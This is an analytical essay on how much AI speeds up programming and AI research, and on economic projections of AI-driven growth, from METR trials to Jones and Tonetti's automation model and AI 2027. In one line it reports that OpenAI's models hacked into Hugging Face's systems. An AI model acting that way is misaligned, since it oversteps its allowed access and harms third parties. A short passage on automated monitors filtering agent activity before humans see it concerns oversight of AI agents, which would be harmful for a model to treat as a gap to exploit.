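It took decades to find out what was holding back drug discovery and air travel, but software offers a quicker test. Programmers were among the first workers to use AI heavily, and their systems record almost every stage of the work, from a single line of code to a finished program. Researchers can compare how much faster AI makes one task with how much more a programmer, a firm or an AI laboratory gets done. The results are a better guide to other desk work than to nursing or construction, though programming is probably a favourable case for AI even among desk jobs.

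### Single tasks

Early experiments used small, self-contained exercises and found large gains. In one, programmers who wrote a very basic web server with AI help were 56 percent faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such gains carry over to real work. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 tasks they already wanted to do in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The tasks took two hours on average, and the programmers had worked on their projects for about five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. Because the programmers had defined the tasks beforehand, nobody could appear faster by splitting one job into several.

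| | Change in time per task with AI available |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' own forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The programmers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they had worked at about 0.84 times their usual speed, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. Many of the causes were specific to the setting. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the programmers already knew them well. They also mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed, so the measured slowdown is out of date.

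METR (2026), which had run the trial, started another in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time AI cut the original programmers' time by an estimated 18 percent and the newcomers' by 4 percent. Both margins of error include zero (the first runs from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more). METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because programmers increasingly refuse to work without AI.

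Some programmers declined to take part. Of those who took part, between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose this programmer has one such task and eight two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up. AI halves the total from 36 hours to 18. But if the programmer submits only the eight two-hour tasks, the experiment finds no effect.

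METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred more people. Programmers who ran several AI agents (programs that work through a task on their own) at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much AI's effect had grown since early 2025.

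*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall speedup of 6 percent and finds a range of 5 to 25 percent, depending on the tasks and programmers. Deliberately choosing values that favoured AI raised the overall figure to 20 percent. No reanalysis can recover tasks that nobody submitted, and some were already missing from the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in that trial recalls holding back work that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

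### What a programmer produces in a month

Researchers can track what people produce without asking anyone to give up AI, but this makes it harder to tell what caused a change. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that AI had raised programmers' output by 3.6 percent by the end of 2024. Only experienced programmers gained, although beginners used AI for more of their code. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), by the same research team, estimates that AI was writing about 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States. AI can therefore write a large share of the code while output hardly rises, presumably because much of that code replaces what people would have written themselves.

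Later tools seem to have done more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at one business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for checking before it is merged into the shared code. The average programmer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

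Some of that rise might have happened without AI. When He and colleagues compared each programmer only with coworkers in the same month, they estimated the gain from AI at 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave gains of 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero. They argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use, because they attribute much of that growth to general changes over time. The evidence that AI helped is fairly secure, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

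Output rose by about 12 percent when a programmer first used AI and kept rising for months. In one analysis, it had doubled after nine months. A trial that lasts a few weeks would measure only the initial jump, which may be one reason the studies disagree. The growth could come from practice, better AI models or both. The researchers tried to separate these causes by looking for a jump in output after each new model came out, but an invented release date in August 2025 produced as large a jump as the real ones.

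People who are given a target may find ways to meet it without doing more work. However, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so programmers weren't just cutting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure the value of the added code. Spending on the company's main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per programmer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, more than a tenfold rise per pull request.

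AI raised output by 44 percent in codebases the company had started since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which programmers working on large, mature projects were slower with AI.

### Where the extra code piled up

At He's company, total pull requests more than tripled, partly because there were more programmers. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The table shows how the company coped.

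| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The share of pull requests that programmers commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent, but the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, so programmers commented on about 1.7 times as many as before. If they could not have commented on more, and the company had required comments on 39 percent of pull requests, the total could have grown only 1.7-fold. Instead, the company let AI and quick approvals replace much of the careful human reading. Human review stopped limiting the number of merged changes because the company did less of it per change, not because people got much faster at it.

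Whether this cleared the bottleneck or only removed a safeguard depends on what the missing reviews would have caught. The share of changes that programmers later reversed fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it can't rule out defects that take longer to surface or code that will be hard to maintain. The merge rate is weaker evidence of quality, because changes are easier to merge when the checks are looser. When people did review AI-written changes, those changes took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of the same size.

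The company also encouraged AI use and put no limit on spending. He and colleagues suggest reading their estimates as an upper bound, not as typical of the industry.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides an outside check, using public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that had no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so it probably comes from a few very active people. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Their rate was already low before such agents were in use, so AI doesn't fully explain it.

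### From code to software that people use

After a change is merged, more work remains before it becomes part of a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub through these later stages. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. They studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as people type; agents that work alongside the programmer; and agents that work alone. The table shows their combined effect.

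| Measure | Times as much after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Excluding agents that work alone, commits rise by 140 percent, far more than the 30 percent rise in releases. People usually quote a 180 percent rise in commits, which includes those agents. Comparing that figure with the rise in releases is slightly unfair because, as Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* explains, the release figure leaves out these agents, which cannot release software directly.

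Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. Their estimates imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. An elasticity this low means that extra code adds little to the number of releases unless human effort also increases. For example, if human effort carries half the weight in producing a release and doesn't increase, releases can rise by at most 26 percent under the ceiling formula for workers who can't move, even with unlimited code.

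The estimate is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, and it comes from tasks within a single production process, where evidence has been scarce. But Demirer and colleagues infer it from how quickly the gains shrink. If AI writes wordier code, the lines-of-code figure is too high, which makes the gains seem to shrink faster and the elasticity look lower than it is. Counting releases can understate output, because a release with twice as many new features still counts as one, so output may have risen by more than 30 percent.

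The two studies found the bottleneck in different places. Pull requests rose by roughly similar amounts, 2.5-fold among the GitHub programmers and about twofold at He's company, but much of the GitHub gain disappeared after the pull request stage. He and colleagues didn't measure releases or sales, so the amount of useful software that reached the company's customers may have grown much less than twofold.

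Users may be the final bottleneck. The number of new apps has risen since 2025 in Apple's App Store, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, but has changed little on the software site SourceForge. Demirer and colleagues found no increase on any of the four in how much people used new apps during their first three months, and a growing share of the apps found hardly any audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, but we can't tell which from these data. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't need to attract an audience.

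Demirer suggests that firms use smaller teams and move people to merging, releasing and maintaining software. In the economists' models, such reallocation would raise the ceiling, though good programmers aren't necessarily good at working out what customers want.

### Code output at an AI laboratory

Evidence from inside AI laboratories is the most direct evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development, but the laboratories report it themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says this evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public when it published its figures in a June 2026 essay. A company preparing to go public has reasons to present its progress as fast, although Anthropic also called for the option of an industry-wide pause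 in that essay.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the company's merged code in May. It adds that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The overstatement could be large, judging by the GitHub data, where people who adopted agents that work alongside them also wrote about eight times as many lines of code but submitted only 65 percent more pull requests and released only 20 percent more software. Anthropic's engineers may do better than that with more recent models, but counting lines of code can't establish whether they do.

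Some local speedups are much larger. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The goal and the test of success are fixed in advance, and Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speedup of real training.

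Code review has become the next bottleneck at Anthropic, where engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. The company describes this as a signature of Amdahl's law. Staff also come up with far more ideas and tools than it can pursue. Much like He's company, Anthropic has responded by having Claude check every proposed change. In a retrospective test, this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website, leaving the rest for people or other tools to find.

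The essay also argues that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to choose research directions well, because people could spend their time setting direction, which is a small fraction of the work. This doesn't follow under Amdahl's formula. If setting direction took 5 percent of the original time and never got faster, research could become at most 20 times faster. That would be an enormous one-time increase in speed, but the acceleration would stop there unless the remaining 5 percent also shrank.

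### Why people overestimate their own speedup

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its best model than they would without any AI, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings. If its staff overestimated by the same factor as the programmers in METR's first trial, the true figure would be about 2.7 times, though there is no particular reason to expect that they did.

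People asked how much AI has sped up their work probably think first of the tasks that shrank. An afternoon's work that a new model does in ten minutes is easier to remember than the reading, checking and meetings that fill the rest of the week and now limit how much gets done. Someone whose programming took up half the week and became ten times faster may well give an answer closer to ten than to the true overall figure of 1.8.

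Faulty memory can't be the whole explanation, because the programmers in METR's trial were just as optimistic before they started, and the outside experts were more optimistic still. Even accurate individual answers don't measure the speedup of a whole laboratory. If most teams become four times faster but everyone has to wait for one team that is only 1.5 times faster, the laboratory becomes about 1.5 times faster until it reassigns people or changes how it works.

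The best reply is that people don't have to keep doing tasks in the old proportions. A researcher who can run a hundred analyses with little effort may not need to think so carefully about which one to run. In the example where programming takes half the week, the overall speedup is 1.8 if both halves of the work have to grow together, but 3.2 if the elasticity of substitution between them is one. So the person who says "four times" may be exaggerating less than Amdahl's formula implies.

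Redirected work can also make a speedup look more valuable than it is. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were clearly useful, but the company had long put them off, so they were presumably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's usual work. Because speed and value can differ in this way, METR (2026) asked about them separately in an early 2026 survey on AI use. METR still treats surveys as a flawed complement to other evidence, because people find it hard to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

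### How much of the research AI can lead

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least "collaborated" on over 90 percent of the work, where collaborating means doing large pieces under close direction. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

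The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, had Claude investigate how staff had done them, and had a separate Claude model rate the level of automation. The obvious weakness of this method is that models from the same family could share a mistaken view of what counts as leading a task. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which would let them check for this error.

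The index measures automation rather than speed. Even if the work that Claude leads had once filled 26 percent of everyone's time and now took none, research would be only 1.35 times faster, and people still have to supervise that work. The larger share of work in which Claude collaborates could add more, but the index doesn't measure how much.

Supervision of AI agents is also becoming selective. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Each week, automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of their activity for further checks, and about 50 of these reach a human. As with code review, Anthropic is relying on AI to make up for a shortage of human attention.

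Models that misbehave can also delay research. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of the startup Hugging Face.

AI seems to be improving more slowly at judgement than at execution. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which knew how each session had ended, judged the answers. It preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20 percent of the time. So Claude may be useful as a second opinion, but replacing the researcher with it would often make things worse.

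Claude agents got a more impressive result in an open-ended experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. They worked on how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one, and closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

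A later test outside Anthropic went less well. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported on a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its general index of AI capabilities.

### Whether AI progress itself has sped up

If AI greatly accelerated AI research, models should improve faster than before, and in spring 2026 they seemed to. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months with Claude Mythos Preview, and asks whether a faster trend had begun. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looked at similar evidence and concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. A single strong model can't show whether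 the trend has changed, because progress is uneven from release to release. A company that saves several improvements for one model will seem to speed up and then slow down.

Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it can attribute to AI, although Cotra thinks it has already reached that point. If the company is right, eight times as much code and what staff estimate is four times as much output have so far produced less than twice the progress. Slow experiments, scarce computing power and the limits of human judgement could explain the difference, but the code and output figures could also be exaggerated.

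## Projections of AI's effect on growth and why they disagree

A faster AI laboratory affects the rest of the economy only if its products change how other people work. Economists and AI forecasters have projected effects ranging from a gain too small to notice to infinite income before 2060.

### Small estimates for the next ten years

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the following decade. He expected AI to profitably affect about 4.6 percent of the economy's work within ten years and cut the cost of that work by about 14 percent. Using Hulten's theorem, he multiplied the two to get a total gain of roughly 0.7 percent over the decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year.

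After ten years, output would be less than 1 percent higher on the first estimate and about 7 percent higher on the second. The difference comes from how much work AI is assumed to affect and how much it saves there, not from bottlenecks. Both estimates leave out any effect of AI on research and cover only tasks that AI seemed likely to take on soon. They are reasonable for a modest technology over a short period, but they don't cover what would happen if AI learned to do most jobs.

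### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti base their longer projection on the history of automation. In their model, production requires a fixed list of tasks, and firms use either people or machines for each one, whichever is cheaper. A machine can fully replace a person within a task, but the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3.

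In this model, automating a task raises productivity only after the switch, because machines keep improving at the task while people get better at it slowly. Suppose people do a task for $100 and a machine could do it for $120, but the machine's cost falls by 4 percent a year. After about four and a half years the two costs are equal and the firm switches. The switch itself saves nothing, but ten years later the machine does the task for $66.

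Whether automation explains growth therefore depends on whether these later gains count as automation. The two economists compare this with asking how much growth comes from new firms such as Apple and Google. New firms account for very little growth if only their first year counts, and nearly all of it if every firm founded since 1900 counts as new.

Their main equation divides productivity growth into two parts:

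productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Baseline growth covers people getting better at given tasks, plus anything that helps every task equally. Productivity in American private business grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. Capital's share averaged 35 percent and machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, which together account for about 1.3 points of annual growth and leave a baseline of −0.1 points.

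Each worker produces far more than in 1950, even though people contributed so little, because machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks every year and let people concentrate on the rest. With an elasticity of 0.3, this concentration alone would make labour 2.4 percent more productive each year, slightly more than the 2.3 percent in the data. The official figures also count better education separately. Jones and Tonetti doubt that today's graduates, without a computer, could invert a matrix or write an essay much better than the graduates of 1950.

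The model also explains a puzzle in the standard accounts, where capital seems to have become 1 percent less effective every year. Machines were improving, but firms were spreading them over more and more tasks.

To see how much automation mattered, the two economists calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. Productivity growth would have been 87 percent lower, so productivity would have risen by about 12 percent over the whole period instead of more than doubling. Machines would have kept doing the same third of the work, and that work's share of total costs would have shrunk almost to nothing. The calculation assumes that inventors would have worked just as hard to improve machines that nobody could put to new uses, which is unlikely.

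The automation rate is the weakest part of the accounting. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate what share machines were doing in each decade. Its answers imply that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary.

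The results are very sensitive to it. If the true automation rate was half as high, machines improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and baseline growth explains nearly everything. Changing the elasticity matters less, though still a good deal. With an elasticity of 0.1, the loss from halting automation in 1950 falls from 87 to 57 percent of productivity growth, and with 0.5 it rises to 134 percent. (It can exceed 100 percent because the baseline is then strongly negative.)

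### The slow and fast simulations

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Firms spend a fixed share of output on research, and the resulting ideas improve machines much more than people. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, which raises output and pays for more research. But ideas get harder to find, so research must grow by 3 percent a year to keep the stock of ideas growing by 1 percent a year.

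Their slow projection continues the trend for all private business, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Their fast projection uses the gap of 9.5 percentage points found in the computer industry. Jones calls the fast case "Moore's Law everywhere" in his May 2026 slides, which give slightly higher figures than the March paper.

| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
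| Growth in income per person at the start (2020) | 2.0% | 4.2% (4.7% in the slides) |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | Almost 10% in 2040 (13% in the slides) |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 (15% in the slides) | About 2.4 times as high in 2040 (3.2 times in the slides) |

In the simulation's fast case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Even at that pace, automating the last weak links takes almost 40 years. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of more than 4 percent, but the American economy has grown much more slowly than that, except when it rebounded from the pandemic in 2021. If the fast case began in 2027, the same delay would put the explosion in income in the 2060s.

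The two cases differ in how strongly research feeds back into output. In the slow case, a 1 percent increase in output funds research that eventually raises output by a further 0.95 percent. Each round of increases is a little smaller than the last, so growth rises but doesn't explode. In the fast case, each 1 percent increase leads to a further 2 percent increase, and nothing in the model stops growth from accelerating until income is infinite.

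In the slow case, growth climbs towards 19 percent a year, but only after many generations. That figure depends heavily on two assumptions. If the feedback were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the rate would be 9 percent. The rate is also proportional to population growth, which the model holds at 1 percent a year forever. If population grew by a third of a percent a year instead, the rate would be about 6 percent.

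Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines eventually do every task, leave 3 percent to people permanently, or approach full automation without ever reaching it. In the slow case, this makes no visible difference to growth for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines do every task, and otherwise falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate of human improvement. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, describes this as explosive growth with a 75-year delay. It also puts infinite income about two centuries away, so the 75 years are better read as the period in which the three scenarios can't be told apart.

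Jones adds that weak links might bring the dangers of AI sooner even as they delay its benefits. Raising output requires progress on nearly every link, but someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one, for example by hacking the financial system.

### Which assumptions make growth slow

Over the next few decades, the pace of automation matters more than weak links, although the paper's title emphasizes weak links. An earlier version by Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and projected income 19 percent above trend in 2060, not very different from the later version's 13 percent. If automation proceeds at the pace of the computer industry instead of that of private business, the projected gain rises from 13 percent to infinity.

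This comparison slightly understates the effect of the elasticity. Whenever Jones and Tonetti change it, they adjust other numbers so that the model still fits American growth since 1950, which keeps the early years of the simulation similar. In the long run, growth in the main scenario eventually explodes with an elasticity of 0.5 but not with 0.3.

Their equations can also be used to convert a growth forecast into an automation forecast. If capital's share of income is stable, growth in income per person is roughly the rate of human improvement plus the automation rate divided by one minus the elasticity. The table applies this rule with human improvement of 0.5 percent a year and ignores other sources of productivity.

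| Growth in income per person | Remaining human tasks automated each year (elasticity 0.3) | The same with an elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 13.7% | 9.8% |
| 30% | 20.7% | 14.8% |

The historical rate is 1.7 percent. Clancy and Besiroglu define explosive growth as ten times the usual rate for a decade, or about 20 percent a year. To reach that with an elasticity of 0.3, machines would have to take over about three quarters of the remaining human tasks in ten years. Anyone who finds that pace plausible should expect explosive growth even in an economy full of weak links. Rejecting explosive growth doesn't require settling the debate about elasticities, since it is enough to find that pace absurd.

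Jones and Tonetti describe their two cases as extremes and expect a mix of both, but the fast case isn't an upper limit on what AI might do, because it is based on only part of one industry's past performance. Productivity in the computer industry grew by 12.8 percent a year from 1987 to 2017. About 9 points of that was baseline growth, which the simulation doesn't extend to the wider economy, since it would be strange to expect that much baseline growth in plumbing or teaching.

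### What critics would change

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that economists could have written it ten years ago. One change it suggests is to let inventors target bottlenecks. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task at the same rate, but in practice inventors have the most to gain from speeding up the slowest tasks.

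This objection is weaker than it looks. As Clancy pointed out, inventors have long had this incentive, so the historical automation rate already reflects it. The model also assumes that firms tend to automate the most labour-intensive tasks first. The objection would change the forecast much only if AI made research better at clearing bottlenecks than it used to be.

The essay's point about self-improvement is harder to answer. Research spending in the model is a fixed share of output, so it can't grow faster than the economy, and ideas about AI have the same effect as ideas about anything else. The model therefore can't represent AI making AI research ten times faster while the rest of the economy stays the same. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues give software research its own feedback loop, but nobody has yet combined such loops with weak links as strong as those in Jones and Tonetti's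 model and fitted the result to the same history.

Another suggestion is to let machines help people with the tasks that machines can't do alone. In the model, each task belongs either to people or to machines, and people get only 0.5 percent better at theirs each year. The two economists chose that figure partly by introspection. Suppose AI raised it to 2.5 percent, for example by helping electricians find faults faster. By the rule above, income would grow 2 percentage points a year faster, almost the same gain as from doubling the automation rate. This faster improvement would also raise the long-run growth rate in the scenario where some tasks always need people.

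The essay proposes treating AI systems as a third kind of worker, whose numbers grow with investment. This change would add most to the model if the same system could move into many tasks at once. Machines in the existing model can already replace people completely within a task, so a digital worker that could do only a few things would be equivalent to a good machine.

Some critics go further and reject the historical automation rate as a guide. Most earlier machines did one job each, while a system that learns many jobs could take over whole groups of tasks in a few years. On this view, robots that can learn ordinary physical work may arrive around 2030, and after that the bottlenecks would be things like energy rather than human labour. The model's data couldn't show such a change in the rate, because the series for private business ends in 2023 and the one for computers ends in 2017.

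Jones uses self-driving cars as an example of how slowly such changes happen. A driverless car first won the American defence department's desert race in 2005, more than 20 years ago. Driving is a single task with obvious commercial value, and companies spent heavily on automating it. The example is good evidence that widespread use can come decades after an impressive demonstration, but weaker evidence about systems that learn in a different way. Jones himself expects AI to change the world more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

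The essay concedes that suggesting changes is much easier than building them into a model. Jones and Tonetti's estimates have also changed as they revise their work. Balsinde reports from their February talk that automation accounted for around half of past growth, while the March paper puts the loss from freezing automation in 1950 at 87 percent. The direction of their argument has stayed the same, but specific figures, such as 13 percent in 2060, are uncertain.

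### The case for explosive growth

In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth in an economy where AI can replace most human labour. Their main argument in favour is that firms can't buy a larger population, but they can buy more computers to run AI workers. Doubling the computers, machines and buildings would alone roughly double output. A larger economy also produces more ideas, so output should more than double, and reinvesting the gains would make growth accelerate.

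They considered nine objections, including production bottlenecks and the possibility of slow automation. They thought most were unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but they didn't dismiss physical bottlenecks or the pace of automation, and they concluded that nobody should be highly confident either way. Their argument is about what follows once AI can do nearly everything. Jones and Tonetti's slow case mostly describes the years before that point, so both can be right.

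### AI 2027 and its research multipliers

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a forecast about the speed of AI research rather than national income. They first estimated how long people would need to reach a series of milestones without help from AI, then how much AI would speed up the work. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* summarises their median estimates.

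| Milestone | Years of work since the previous milestone, without AI help | Speed of AI research once AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all coding for AI research as well as the best engineer, but much faster and cheaper | 2.5 to 6 | 5 times |
| AI does the whole job of the best human AI researcher | 3.4 | 25 times |
| AI is vastly better at AI research than any person | 19 | 250 times |
| AI is much better than the best person at every cognitive task | 95 | 2,000 times |

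The forecasters' starting point was a top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which they expected AI to reach in 2026. Lifland later pointed out that the first row, unlike the others, includes the effect of growing computing power.

The last three steps add up to about 117 years of work, but they would take about 22 months if research ran at each milestone's speed until it reached the next. Lifland was less confident than the forecast's title suggests, and gave superintelligence by the end of 2027 a chance of about 20 percent.

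The essay objects that such large multipliers require AI to speed up almost every detail of the work. By Amdahl's formula, research can go 25 times faster only if the part that AI can't speed up took no more than 4 percent of the original time, or 96 minutes of a 40-hour week. The limit is under ten minutes for a 250-fold speedup and just over one minute for a 2,000-fold speedup. Yet AI research also involves cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety, and the list of tasks keeps growing.

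The forecasters had anticipated this objection. They imagined an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but can't speed up running them, which takes half of the researchers' time. Such an AI could still more than double the pace of progress, because researchers would learn more from each experiment. This is correct, since Amdahl's law covers doing the same work in less time, not doing more valuable work. But better choices can't easily produce the larger multipliers. If running experiments still took half of the original time, the time savings could at most double the pace, and the chosen experiments would have to be 125 times as valuable to make progress 250 times as fast.

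The more effective reply was that, by the milestones' definition, an AI that does the whole job of the best researcher has no research tasks left that hold it back. A participant identified as Ryan said such an AI would probably have to match the best human experts at basically everything except vision. The essay's author agreed that the argument had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones.

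The forecasters also allowed for bottlenecks at the earlier stage, when AI becomes a superhuman coder. They define this as a company being able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. They expect 900 times as much coding to make research only five times faster.

Under this definition, a research task that proves very hard to automate delays the milestone, and the 25-fold speed that comes with it, until somebody solves that task. The bottleneck argument therefore applies to the estimates of how long each step takes. The 95 years for the last step, for example, come from a chain of informal guesses about how that step compares with the previous one.

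Uneven progress could also make the forecast too slow. An AI that can do every research task except one has not reached the milestone, but it may have made the other tasks much faster. If the AI takes a long time to master the last task, research would benefit from this partial speedup for longer than the forecast allows for. Whether the hard tasks delay superintelligence overall depends on how much the AI can achieve before it masters them.

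One of the forecasters replied that their analysis had accounted for bottlenecks, but accepted the essay's criticism that plans for complex projects are usually too optimistic. Another commenter thought computing power deserved more attention in the essay. He imagined a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster than humans, and expected mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times faster. Having many different activities wouldn't slow the mathematicians down if every activity sped up. Unlike mathematics, AI research needs experiments, so the shortage of computing power that Whitfill and Wu studied may be a more serious obstacle than the variety of tasks.

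The evidence from laboratories doesn't yet settle the dispute. The forecasters expected research to go between 1.05 and 1.6 times as fast after AI had mastered RE-Bench. Anthropic's statement that AI has not yet doubled its sustained rate of progress fits both that range and a bottleneck that will last for many years. The essay suggests watching whether AI speeds up a growing share of research tasks with less supervision, which would favor the forecast, or keeps speeding up the same few tasks, which would favor the objection.

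### Three inputs behind each projection

Most of the disagreement comes from the first input in this table. The third also matters a lot, because a projection that leaves out feedback from research can show a large gain but not a lasting acceleration.

| Projection | Result | How fast machines take over tasks | How easily tasks substitute | Does faster research feed back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 points a year of extra productivity growth for a decade | About 4.6 percent of the economy's work in ten years | Hardly matters for gains this small | No |
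| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year for a decade | More of the economy's work in ten years | Hardly matters for gains this small | No |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Income 13 percent above trend in 2060 | 1.7 percent of remaining human tasks a year at first | Poorly (elasticity 0.3) | Yes, but only as the whole economy grows |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Infinite income before 2060, unless some tasks always need people | 4 percent of remaining human tasks a year at first | Poorly (elasticity 0.3) | Yes, but only as the whole economy grows |
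| Erdil and Besiroglu | Explosive growth plausible, but not certain | AI eventually replaces most labour; pace uncertain | Physical bottlenecks remain an open question | Yes |
| *AI 2027* | AI research up to 2,000 times as fast | All AI research tasks within a few years | Better choice of experiments partly makes up for slow ones | Yes, directly within AI research |
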